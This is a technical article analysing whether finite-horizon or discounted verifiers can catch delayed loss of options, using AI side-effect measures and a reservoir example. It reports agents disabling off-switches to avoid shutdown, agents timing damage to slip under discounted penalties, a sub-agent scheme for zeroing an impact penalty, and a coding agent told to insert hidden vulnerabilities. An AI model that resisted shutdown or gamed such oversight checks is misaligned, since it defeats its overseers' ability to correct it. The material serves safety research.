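# Can a finite-horizon or discounted check bound the loss of options that arises arbitrarily late?

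## What the check is meant to establish

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, an option is a state of the world that someone can still reach, or a goal they can still achieve, from the present state. Several proposed safety requirements forbid an AI system to destroy options. For example, a robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room removes the option of putting flowers in it. To check such a requirement before the robot moves, engineers need a description of how the room responds to the robot, and they have to decide how many steps ahead to examine. Usually they examine a fixed number of steps or give later losses less weight. But some actions remove an option only after a long delay, and the requirements don't limit that delay. Whether either kind of check can bound losses that come arbitrarily late depends on what the check has to prove.

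Designers want to protect options because they expect to correct their own mistakes. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot with a badly chosen reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour. The designers can fix the formula at once, but the fix comes too late if the robot has already broken expensive equipment. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) modelled this situation as a game in which a human reveals the true objective only after some time. They proved that the machine's best strategy until then balances its provisional objective against its ability to achieve a range of later ones.

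### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that equip a system with a quantitative guarantee instead of relying mainly on tests. The guarantee depends on a world model, a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions, and on a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable. A procedure called a verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model.

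In the formal version, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random and possibly using memory of the past. A world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set because modellers cannot always assign probabilities to things such as human behaviour. A specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody comes to harm. The verifier computes or estimates that number and must confirm the specification for every member of the set.

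Dalrymple and colleagues ranked verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning that the true probability never exceeds the verifier's bound if the world model is right. They held that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

Under their definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects that bear on the specification, with no time limit. In practice, the specification itself often sets a limit. Dalrymple and colleagues used a limit of *n* steps when they illustrated how errors in a world model weaken a guarantee. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) gives a certificate that bounds the probability that an agent operating software tools enters an unsafe state within *T* steps, whatever controller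 picks among the permitted actions. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an efficient way to certify that a system stays open to human correction, but only over a finite horizon.

The framework has public backing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research directions. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59m programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems. Part of the programme is devoted to ARIA's tools for maintaining formal world models and specifications and for checking proof certificates. The programme's emphasis has changed since it began. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the original aim in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could bring economic gains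 in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees.

### Markov decision processes and reachability

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a world model that has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state $s$ and action $a$, fixed probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state $s'$. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. Given a policy and a starting state, the MDP generates an infinite random path of states.

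Reachability concerns the paths that enter a chosen set of target states $G$. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the standard definitions. A path satisfies bounded reachability if it enters $G$ within $k$ steps, and unbounded reachability if it enters $G$ at any time at all. The value of a state is the highest probability of ever entering $G$ that any policy can secure from there:

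$$V_G(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \Pr\nolimits^{\pi}_{s}(\text{the path enters } G \text{ at some time}).$$

In a finite MDP, some policy that takes one fixed action in each state attains this maximum. Replacing "at some time" with "within $i$ steps" gives a lower or equal number. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates the classical result that this number never falls as $i$ grows and converges to $V_G(s)$.

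### Measures of the options that remain

Relative reachability compares what an agent can still reach with what it could have reached otherwise. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, first scored how easily an agent can get from a state $x$ to a state $y$:

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right].$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ multiplies the weight of an event once for each step of delay. With $\gamma_r=0.9$, a state exactly ten steps away scores about 0.35. With $\gamma_r=1$, delay does not lower the score, which is then the highest probability of ever reaching $y$.

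Let $s_t$ be the state at time $t$ and $s'_t$ the baseline state, usually the one that would have come about had the agent done nothing. The relative reachability measure is the average loss of reachability over all states $y$ in the set of states $\mathcal{S}$:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}}\max\bigl(0,\;R(s'_t;y)-R(s_t;y)\bigr).$$

Taking the maximum with zero prevents gains in one place from cancelling losses in another. Averaging over all states fixes a flaw in an older measure, which was based only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. That measure reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so it penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a gridworld, a small simulated environment of squares, where a box blocks the agent's path. The agent cannot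 restore the starting state whichever way it pushes the box, but pushing it into a corner makes many more states unreachable than pushing it sideways, and only the averaged measure reflects this.

Attainable utility replaces states by reward functions. For a set $\mathcal{R}$ of them, let $V_r(s)$ be the highest discounted total of reward $r$ that an agent can collect from $s$. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the measure is

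$$d_{AU}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\bigl|V_r(s'_t)-V_r(s_t)\bigr|.$$

Turner and colleagues introduced this measure as attainable utility preservation. They counted gains as well as losses because an agent that hides from its operators to avoid shutdown becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure of losses alone would not detect that gain. They drew the auxiliary reward functions at random, and in their gridworlds five were enough to produce cautious behaviour. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on the measure, replacing the values $V_r$ with arbitrary scoring functions.

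*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposed future-task measures, which reward an agent for remaining able to complete a randomly drawn later task in the same environment. In deterministic environments, the version with a baseline produces the same incentives as relative reachability. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna called all three measures variations of the same idea.

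These measures were designed as penalties that an agent subtracts from its reward while it learns or plans, so a large enough reward can outweigh them. A verifier can instead use the same measures in a specification, by setting a limit and checking whether the system ever exceeds it.

### Baselines and rollouts

The baseline determines which changes the measure attributes to the agent. If the baseline is the starting state, the measure penalizes the agent for every irreversible change, including those that other people cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so an agent penalized for this change has an incentive to take the dish away.

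Comparing with a world in which the agent has done nothing since the start removes that incentive, since the customer eats the sushi in that world too, but it can create another. Suppose an agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. The vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so after collecting the reward, the agent can make its own world more like that one by putting the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline of Turner and colleagues avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step.

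One-step comparisons overlook delayed effects. When an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it hits the ground, its destruction has become part of the default outcome. Turner and colleagues gave an example in which an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two time steps, and the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step that it stays on. Doing nothing at the first step lowers the attainable total by only 1, because the agent can still disable the switch at the second. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a difference of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their default discount factor of 0.996.

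They addressed this with rollouts, which simulate what happens from a given state under a fixed policy, usually doing nothing. One rollout starts after the action and another from the baseline, and the verifier compares them at later steps. In the off-switch case, the agent is still running in one rollout and has shut down in the other.

Rollouts do not fix every problem with the stepwise baseline. Krakovna and colleagues described an agent that must open a door to go shopping, after which the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. A rollout penalizes the agent for opening the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. They therefore recommended running the baseline from the beginning of the episode. All these choices assume that "doing nothing"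 has a clear meaning. It does in a gridworld with a special idle action, but Krakovna conceded on AXRP that it is much less well defined in the real world.

### Two time limits

Turning these measures into a check requires choosing two lengths of time. The onset horizon, $H$, is how many steps into the future the check searches for the moment of loss. The valuation horizon, $h$, is how many steps the check allows for exercising an option when testing whether that option is still open.

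The planning agents of Turner and colleagues illustrate an onset horizon. Each agent evaluated an action by supposing that it would then do nothing until time step 9, and most of them compared the auxiliary values at that point with those from doing nothing throughout. The check does not examine the tail, which is everything after step 9. A loss in the tail counts only if the values at step 9 already reflect it. Often they do not, because an optimal policy that starts at step 9 may be able to use the option before it disappears. Krakovna and colleagues noted this limitation of comparing rollouts at a single time step. The gridworld episodes lasted at most 20 steps, so the tail was short.

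The future-task algorithm of Krakovna and colleagues, for example, has a valuation horizon. It draws a goal and simulates an agent pursuing it for at most $T_{\max}$ steps. A goal one step beyond the limit receives zero value, the same as a goal that no policy can ever reach.

If $H$ is too small, the loss happens after the period examined. If $h$ is too small, the verifier may class an option as closed from the start, in both the baseline and the agent's course, so its actual loss later does not change the comparison. Lengthening one limit does not correct the error caused by the other being too short.

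Discount factors can stand in for both. Krakovna and colleagues compared whole rollouts by means of a weighted average,

$$RV(s_t)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,V\bigl(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\bigr),$$

where $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing from $s_t$, and $V$ is the value of some option there. The factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of moments far along the rollout, which makes it a gradual onset horizon. Reachability has its own factor $\gamma_r$ inside $V$, and that one reduces the weight of goals that take long to reach. Setting $\gamma_r=1$ therefore does not remove discounting from the search for late losses.

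### Two specifications

The requirement "do not destroy this option" has at least two precise readings. One treats option loss as an event. Let $G$ be the goal and let $L$ be the set of states from which no policy has any chance of ever reaching $G$. The option is lost when the path enters $L$, and the specification requires that

$$\Pr(\text{the path ever enters } L)\le\varepsilon$$

for some tolerance $\varepsilon$. This is a reachability question with another one inside it. The inner question, whether $G$ is still within reach, defines $L$; the outer question is whether the system's path ever gets there. A valuation horizon shortens the inner question and an onset horizon the outer one. Loss in this sense is permanent, for if any action led out of $L$ to a state with some chance of reaching $G$, the state before it would have had some chance too.

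The other reading compares numbers. At each moment $t$ the verifier takes the expected value of the option in the baseline and subtracts its expected value in the system's own course:

$$\Delta_t=\mathbb{E}[V(s'_t)]-\mathbb{E}[V(s_t)],$$

and the specification requires $\Delta_t\le\delta$ at every $t$. The two readings can disagree about the same system. An option that would have vanished anyway makes the event happen while the difference stays at zero. If an action merely doubles the time needed to reach a goal, a discounted value falls and $\Delta_t$ rises, though nobody has lost the option for good.

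The probability that the path has entered $L$ by step $t$ never decreases with $t$, while the difference $\Delta_t$ can rise and fall forever. Suppose a machine is out of service one week in ten, and an action shifts the service schedule by a week. If $V$ allows only a few days for using the machine, the action makes the system worse off than the baseline in some weeks, better off in others and equal in the rest, and this pattern repeats forever.

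### The reservoir

The checks can be compared on a single example, in which an AI agent runs a reservoir. Operators can drain the water through a valve at the foot of the dam, and draining is the option at stake. For simplicity, opening a working valve empties the reservoir within one step. The agent may apply a cheap treatment to the valve. The baseline is to leave the valve alone, and in the model an untreated valve works forever.

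In version A, the treated valve seizes permanently exactly $D$ steps after the treatment. The number $D$ is the onset delay, the time between an action and the moment it removes an option. Because an MDP has no memory outside its states, the states must record how many steps have passed since the treatment. A longer delay therefore requires a larger model, with about $D$ states between the treatment and the seizure.

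In version B, each step after the treatment brings a one-in-a-million chance that the valve seizes for good and an equal chance that a crew permanently replaces it with one that never seizes. Otherwise the valve stays as it is. A treated valve is therefore seized, replaced, or still at risk of seizing. On average, it takes 500,000 steps for the valve to seize or be replaced, which is about 57 years if a step lasts an hour. But a valve that is still at risk can seize at any later step, however late.

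Suppose the agent applies the treatment and then does nothing. Immediately after the treatment, the operators could still drain the reservoir in either version, so an undiscounted comparison of the two states without a rollout gives a difference of zero. Along the rollout in version A, $\Delta_t$ is 0 until step $D$ and 1 from then on, and the event of loss is certain. In version B, the two final outcomes are equally likely, so the event has probability $1/2$, and $\Delta_t$ rises gradually from 0 towards $1/2$.

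### One check for all worlds, or a check for each

Write $P_M(H)$ for the probability that the option is lost within $H$ steps in a world model $M$, and $P_M(\infty)$ for the probability that it is ever lost. A verifier that examines $H$ steps can at best establish $P_M(H)$. The figure it wants is $P_M(\infty)$, at least to within a small allowance $\eta>0$ chosen beforehand. The question whether a finite check can bound late losses then splits in two, according to the order in which someone picks the horizon and the world:

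$$\exists H\ \forall M:\quad P_M(\infty)\le P_M(H)+\eta,$$

$$\forall M\ \exists H:\quad P_M(\infty)\le P_M(H)+\eta.$$

In the first line, the question is whether one horizon works in every world model. In the second, the horizon may depend on the model, so a "yes" to the second question does not imply a "yes" to the first. Both questions also arise for the comparison $\Delta_t$, and for a discount factor and penalty limit in place of $H$.

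In the reservoir example, a regulator faces the first question when setting one standard test length for all dams before anyone has measured $D$. An engineer with a complete and correct model of one dam faces the second, because even if a suitable $H$ exists for that dam, the engineer still needs a way to compute it from the model.

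## What a cut-off or a discount leaves out

A regulator who sets one test length for every dam cannot rule out late losses, because for any length, some possible dam passes the test and loses its valve afterwards. Using a discount factor and a penalty limit instead does not help. The proof depends on how much weight each kind of check gives to a loss that arrives $D$ steps after the action.

### Comparing one step ahead

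The simplest check compares an action with doing nothing for one step. In the off-switch example of Turner and colleagues, the agent has two steps in which to prevent its shutdown. If it disables the switch at once, it collects an auxiliary reward of 1 at every step, which adds up to

$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

They put the value of doing nothing at the first step at $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the penalty for disabling the switch at once is

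$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=1.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a comparison with actual shutdown would give 100, while the one-step check gives 1. On a strict reading of the example, the check gives 0, because an agent that waits one step and then disables the switch never shuts down, so it collects the reward at every step in both cases.

The error arises because the check's values are calculated for an agent that, after the first step, acts as well as possible for the auxiliary reward. Such an agent would use its second chance to disable the switch. In the baseline, however, the agent does nothing at the second step either, and it shuts down.

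Turner and colleagues confirmed in experiments that this matters. One of their agents learned without a model of its environment and used the one-step comparison. It disabled the off-switch at the default penalty weight of 0.67 and left it alone only at weights above 1, where it no longer reached its goal in any of the environments. Their planning agent, which compared rollouts, left the switch alone at the default weight.

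A one-step check can detect a later loss if the option's value accumulates over time. Suppose the auxiliary reward in version A of the reservoir is 1 for every step on which the valve works. An untreated valve is then worth $1/(1-\gamma)$ and a treated one $(1-\gamma^D)/(1-\gamma)$. The difference, as a fraction of the full value, is $\gamma^D$. For the option of draining the reservoir once, the difference is zero for any delay longer than a step.

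### Comparing rollouts at one depth

Rollouts remove the assumption that the agent will act to save the option. Suppose the treatment eventually makes a fraction $q$ of all states permanently unreachable, and these states would have stayed reachable in the baseline. If the verifier compares the two rollouts only at depth $k$, with undiscounted reachability, it measures a loss of $q$ when $D\le k$ and zero when $D>k$. The planning agents of Turner and colleagues compared rollouts at step 9, so such an agent would receive the full penalty for a valve that seizes at step 9 and no penalty for one that seizes at step 10.

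Turner and colleagues reported that their results did not depend on the length of the rollouts, as long as the rollouts were long enough to include the relevant interaction with the environment. The designer of a gridworld can confirm that condition because they know when the off-switch will take effect, but an engineer who does not know $D$ has no way to confirm it.

Comparing rollouts at a single depth can also miss early losses. Suppose an action removes an option at step 3 that would have disappeared at step 8 anyway. At step 9 the option is missing from both rollouts, so the difference is zero, although people had five fewer steps to use it.

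### Summing over all depths

The rollout value of Krakovna and colleagues averages over all depths instead of choosing one, giving each depth $k$ the weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. These weights add up to 1, so we can think of the average as a comparison at a randomly drawn depth. With $\gamma=0.99$, the mean depth is 99 steps, and depths in the thousands are possible but very rare.

The penalty for a late loss follows directly. Take a state that stays within reach throughout the baseline rollout, and suppose that after the treatment it stays within reach until step $D$ and is out of reach from then on. With undiscounted reachability, the baseline has rollout value 1. The treated course has the same value at every depth below $D$ and zero from $D$ onwards, so the difference is

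$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=D}^{\infty}\gamma^k=\gamma^D.$$

If this happens to a fraction $q$ of all states and nothing changes for the others, the relative reachability penalty is

$$d=q\,\gamma^D.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor $\gamma^D$ is 0.37 for a delay of $D=100$ steps, 0.0066 for 500 and 0.00004 for 1,000. The penalty never reaches zero, but the penalty for a permanent loss after 1,000 steps is about 1/23,000 of the penalty for the same loss now.

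In version B of the reservoir, the valve has a chance $p$ of seizing at each step and an equal chance of permanent replacement. The probability that it has seized by step $k$ is $\tfrac12\bigl(1-(1-2p)^k\bigr)$. Averaging this over all depths gives

$$\frac{\gamma p}{1-\gamma+2\gamma p}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $p=10^{-6}$, the result is about 0.0001, but the operators eventually lose the valve with probability 0.5.

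An earlier gain can also offset a later loss in the average, because Krakovna and colleagues took the maximum with zero only after summing over depths. Suppose an old valve is equally likely to drain the reservoir or jam permanently when first turned. A treatment guarantees that the valve works for $D$ steps but then makes it seize. The baseline has rollout value $1/2$ and the treated course has $1-\gamma^D$, so the penalty for this option is $\max(0,\gamma^D-1/2)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is zero for every delay of 69 steps or more.

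### An error in the printed recursion

In a deterministic environment, a program can calculate the average recursively. Let $I(s)$ be the state that follows $s$ when the agent does nothing. Separating the first term of the sum from the rest gives

$$RV(s)=(1-\gamma)\,V(s)+\gamma\,RV(I(s)).$$

Krakovna and colleagues printed a different formula:

$$RV(s)=(1-\gamma)\bigl(V(s)+\gamma\,RV(I(s))\bigr).$$

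The printed recursion multiplies the second term by an extra factor of $1-\gamma$, which appears to be a slip. An option that always has value 1 should have rollout value 1, but with $\gamma=0.99$ the recursion gives about 0.01. The extra factor affects delayed losses more, because each further step multiplies the weight by 0.0099 instead of 0.99. A loss two steps away then has about a ten-thousandth of the weight of an immediate one, and rescaling the penalty would not change that ratio.

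Their recursion for the older unreachability measure has the same extra factor. It also uses the reachability $R$ where the definition requires $1-R$, so it gives zero when the baseline state is permanently out of reach. Deriving the recursion for either measure from the sum would avoid these errors. The published results do not show whether the software contained the same errors, because none of the environments where Krakovna and colleagues used these recursions rewarded an agent for causing a delayed loss.

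### The escape delay

A penalty influences an agent only if it outweighs what the agent gains from the action. Let $\beta$ be the penalty scale, the number by which the designer multiplies $d$ before subtracting it from the reward, and let $g$ be the immediate gain from the treatment. The treatment pays when

$$\beta q\gamma^D<g,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad D>\frac{\ln(\beta q/g)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}.$$

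The escape delay is the smallest whole number of steps that satisfies this inequality. In version A, suppose that $\beta=30$, a seized valve puts half of all states out of reach, and the treatment brings a gain of 1. The penalty for an immediate seizure would then be 15. If the seizure is delayed by 269 steps, the penalty is still slightly above 1, but from 270 steps on it is below 1, so the agent applies the treatment.

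| Discount factor | $\gamma^D$ at $D=100$ | $\gamma^D$ at $D=500$ | $\gamma^D$ at $D=1{,}000$ | Escape delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.0066 | 0.00004 | 270 |
| 0.996 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.018 | 676 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 2,707 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 27,080 |

The escape delay grows only with the logarithm of the penalty scale $\beta$. With $\gamma=0.99$, raising $\beta$ from 30 to 300 increases the delay from 270 to 499 steps. To deter a loss 10,000 steps away, the designer would need a scale of about $10^{44}$. At that scale, any measurable immediate loss would outweigh every ordinary gain, and the agent would do almost nothing.

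The discount also gives the agent a reason to prefer damage that arrives later. Suppose two treatments each bring a gain of 1, but one seizes the valve after 200 steps and the other after 300. The agent ends up about 1 worse off with the faster one and about 0.26 better off with the slower one. An agent with many ways of doing its task will therefore tend to choose those whose damage arrives after the escape delay.

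### Options that take time to use

So far, draining the reservoir has taken a single step. If using an option takes $n$ steps, a reachability discount $\gamma_r$ reduces its value to $\gamma_r^{\,n}$ even while it is open. For a loss of such options, the penalty becomes

$$d=q\,\gamma_r^{\,n}\,\gamma^D.$$

Here $D$ is the time until it is too late to start. If draining takes 200 steps and the valve seizes at step 1,000, the operators lose the option at about step 800. With both factors at 0.99, an option that needs 200 steps and is lost after 100 has a combined weight of 0.049. Without the reachability discount, its weight would be 0.37.

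A strict valuation horizon removes slow options from the comparison. Suppose a reservoir takes 200 steps to drain, but the verifier allows only 50. The verifier then assigns the option of draining it zero value both in the baseline and after the treatment. The difference is zero at every depth of the rollout, so a longer onset horizon cannot fix the error.

Turner and colleagues saw a related effect when they varied the discount factor of the auxiliary values in their gridworlds. At low factors, these values depended mostly on what was close to the agent, and the penalty discouraged it from moving. In the environment that tests whether an agent preserves options, the best factor was about 0.996. Performance fell at factors closer to 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

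### Why every fixed check fails

One argument covers a cut-off, a comparison at one depth and a discounted average. Let a check give weight $w_k\ge 0$ to depth $k$, where the weights add up to 1 and do not depend on the world model. A comparison at one depth puts all the weight on a single $k$, a cut-off spreads it over the first $H$ steps, and a discounted average uses $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. If an action removes an option permanently at step $D$, the check records a loss of

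$$W(D)=\sum_{k=D}^{\infty}w_k.$$

Because the weights have a finite sum, $W(D)$ tends to zero as $D$ grows. So for any tolerance $\delta>0$, some delay $D$ gives $W(D)\le\delta$. Version A of the reservoir with that delay is a finite MDP in which the treatment passes the check even though the loss of the valve is certain.

For option loss as an event, the proof is even shorter. Given a horizon $H$, let the valve seize at step $H+1$. Then

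$$P_M(H)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_M(\infty)=1,$$

so no single $H$ satisfies $P_M(\infty)\le P_M(H)+\eta$ in every model, for any allowance $\eta$ below 1.

A better analysis of the same $H$ steps would not help. In a second reservoir, the treated valve could behave identically for $H$ steps and never seize. A rule that uses only those steps must give the same verdict for both reservoirs, so it either approves the treatment where loss is certain or rejects it where it is harmless. A verifier that can inspect the whole model does not have this limitation, because the two models differ in their later transitions.

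The construction needs about $D$ states, but Version B shows that considering only small models does not avoid the problem. Its treated valve has only three conditions, whatever the probability $p$ of seizing at each step. The probability of loss is at most $pH$ within $H$ steps, but eventually reaches $1/2$. With $p=0.01/H$, an $H$-step check therefore gives a probability of at most 1%, while the eventual probability is 50%. A discounted check fails in the same way, since the loss it measures is at most $p\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is below any tolerance if $p is small enough. A horizon that suffices for a whole class of models must depend on both the number of states and how small the probabilities can be.

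Krakovna and colleagues proved that discounted reachability approaches undiscounted reachability as $\gamma_r$ tends to 1. This is consistent with the negative answer because their limit concerns a single model, and a discount factor that gives a close enough approximation in one model may be far too small in another.

A tolerance of exactly zero is a partial exception. Since $\gamma^D$ is always positive, a verifier that could evaluate the whole infinite sum exactly would detect a permanent loss at any delay in version A. But it would also have to reject every action that reduces any option by any amount. Ordinary computer arithmetic also loses the difference to rounding when the delay is long. With $\gamma=0.99$, double-precision numbers round $1-\gamma^D$ to 1 once $D$ exceeds roughly 3,700 steps, so subtracting the two rollout values gives zero.

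### What the gridworld experiments tested

In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties with and without a discount. Their agents were tabular Q-learners, which store an estimated value for each action in each state and improve it by trial and error. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, reducing its random exploration to zero over the first 9,000. The experiments combined three baselines with three measures (relative reachability, attainable utility and the older unreachability measure) and averaged each result over 20 random seeds. The reachability discount was either 0.99 or absent, but attainable utility did not converge without a discount.

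The discount made little difference in the sushi environment but mattered in the vase environment. With the do-nothing baseline and a penalty on decreases only, the agent with discounted relative reachability took the vase off the belt and then put it back, while the agent with undiscounted relative reachability did not put it back. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it doesn't change undiscounted reachability and the agent has no penalty to offset. With a discount, the agent is penalized because the move makes some states slower to reach. The experiment therefore supports undiscounted reachability with that baseline, but for a reason unrelated to late losses.

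Several features of the design prevent it from testing long delays. The vase episodes lasted 20 steps, and $0.99^{20}$ is 0.82, so even a loss at the very end would have kept more than four fifths of its weight. Distances in these small environments were also short. In a worked example with two vases, each one action away from breaking, Krakovna and colleagues calculated a penalty of $(1+\gamma_r)/4$ for breaking one, which is 0.4975 with $\gamma_r=0.99$ and 0.5 without a discount. They varied only the reachability discount $\gamma_r$, but the weight on late moments of a rollout depends on a separate factor, $\gamma$.

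The penalty's tuning also favoured the agents. For each environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight scales between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent could not observe. A search over that range easily compensates for an 18% reduction in the penalty, but it could not compensate for an unknown delay in deployment, because the designer would have to see the late loss to know that the scale was too low. An experiment to test the formula would need delays both shorter and longer than the predicted escape delay, with the same scale throughout.

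### Losses that doing nothing does not trigger

Even an infinitely long inaction rollout, in which the agent does nothing after the action under review, misses losses that the agent's later actions trigger. Suppose treating a valve makes it seize the next time the agent changes the flow of water into the reservoir. The agent never changes the flow in the rollout, so the valve never seizes and the treatment passes the check.

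If the verifier repeats the check at every step, it will find the loss when the agent is about to change the flow. By then, avoiding the loss may mean accepting another harm. If the reservoir is close to overflowing, the operators must either use the valve or accept a flood, and an agent that weighs the penalty against its task may find the change worthwhile. To detect the problem before the treatment, the verifier has to simulate the policy the agent will actually follow. That requires a model of how the environment responds to every action in the policy, whereas an inaction rollout only requires a model of what happens when the agent is idle.

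Checking each action separately also allows small losses to accumulate. Suppose the reservoir has 1,000 outlets of equal importance and each treatment permanently closes one. A limit of 0.005 per action permits every treatment, since each removes 0.001 of the options. After 1,000 treatments, no outlet is left. Applying the same limit to the total difference from a baseline that starts at the beginning of the episode would have stopped the agent after five treatments.

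In some tasks, doing nothing is disastrous, and this conceals other losses. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If the agent stopped acting at any moment, the car would crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in a car that the crash would have ruined anyway. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, noted that starting the baseline earlier does not always help, because the car is already moving at the start if the agent takes over from a human driver on a highway. They considered designing safe baselines for such continuous control tasks an open problem.

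Longer rollouts can also cause problems in environments where small disturbances grow. Lindner and colleagues argued that in a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a state very different from the baseline, so a strong penalty stops the agent from acting. A weaker penalty may not prevent serious side effects, because the measure does not distinguish them from harmless changes such as different weather. Small disturbances need time to grow, so looking further ahead would probably make this worse unless the measure excludes differences that do not affect anyone's options.

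*(In)action rollouts*, a post on LessWrong, describes how an agent might exploit the difference between the simulated course of events and the real one. The agent builds a second agent in a single action and then does nothing. From then on the first agent's behaviour matches the baseline, so only the act of building can incur a penalty. The verifier calculates that penalty by supposing that the first agent stays idle for some number of steps and then pursues an auxiliary goal as well as it can. If the second agent can recognise this situation, the first can program it to respond by restoring every auxiliary value to the baseline level, which makes the penalty zero. In reality the first agent never pursues the auxiliary goal, and once the second agent detects this, the penalty barely restricts it.

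A commenter on the post doubted that the second agent could match the baseline for every goal and every length of idling unless it did nothing. The reply was that this depends on how early the agent can tell which situation it is in. The scheme is theoretical, but it does not depend on a discount or a cut-off, and examining more of the same rollout would not prevent it.

### Penalties calibrated from feedback

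Researchers have since adapted attainable-utility penalties to agents based on language models. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the scores $q_i$ come from a group of overseers, which may be smaller language models, and the penalty compares each proposed action $a$ with a conservative default $a_0$:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\bigl|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\bigr|.$$

The agent chooses the action that maximizes utility minus $\lambda_t\Delta(s,a)$. The weight $\lambda_t$ rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a harmless one, so that the average loss settles at or below a target $\alpha$. The formula contains no rollout, so it reflects delayed harm only if the overseers anticipate that harm when they score the action.

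The method worked well in a test with immediate feedback. A coding agent proposed patches for 300 real software issues and had secret instructions to insert a vulnerability in half of its most thorough patches. Ten overseers scored each patch after seeing it with four randomly chosen files. With a target of 5%, the system deployed a vulnerable patch in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the issues. Always choosing the most conservative patch solved 12.0%, while always choosing the most thorough one solved 29.0% but introduced vulnerabilities in 55.0% of cases. The controller learned right after each choice whether the patch was vulnerable, so the experiment did not involve late losses.

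For delayed feedback, the paper proves a bound that requires a known maximum delay. If every loss comes to light within $D$ rounds, the average loss up to round $t$ is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+D+1}{t+1},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight, $\eta$ is the step size of the adjustment and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the default. With a delay of up to 1,000 rounds, the bound is above 1 after 300 rounds and so excludes nothing, because the average loss cannot exceed 1 anyway. If nobody can name a maximum delay, the bound does not apply. It also limits an average, in which the permanent loss of an option counts as one bad round. The paper acknowledges that the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

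The overseers' foresight affects the weight that the controller needs. A sufficient weight is $B/\kappa$, where $B$ is the largest utility advantage of any action over the default and $\kappa$ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. If the overseers scored actions by discounted future value, $\kappa$ would shrink in proportion to $\gamma^D$. With $B=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=\gamma^{1000}$, $B/\kappa$ is about 23,000. At the coding experiment's step size of 0.3, the controller would have to observe more than 77,000 losses before the weight rose from zero to that level.

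## Deciding how much a late loss should count

A discounted check gives a permanent loss after $D$ steps the weight $\gamma^D$. Whether that weight is too low depends on what people will need then. If the operators are about to demolish the dam, a valve that seizes in ten years won't affect them. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to justify how it weights time, and sometimes a discount is exactly right.

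### The case for discounting

Suppose the option has a fixed probability $1-\gamma$ of ceasing to matter at each step, for example because the operators close the dam. The probability that it still matters after $D$ steps is $\gamma^D$, so the discounted check gives the true chance that the loss harms anyone. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) described the same justification in *Time Consistent Discounting*, using an agent that dies with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step and does not care what happens afterwards.

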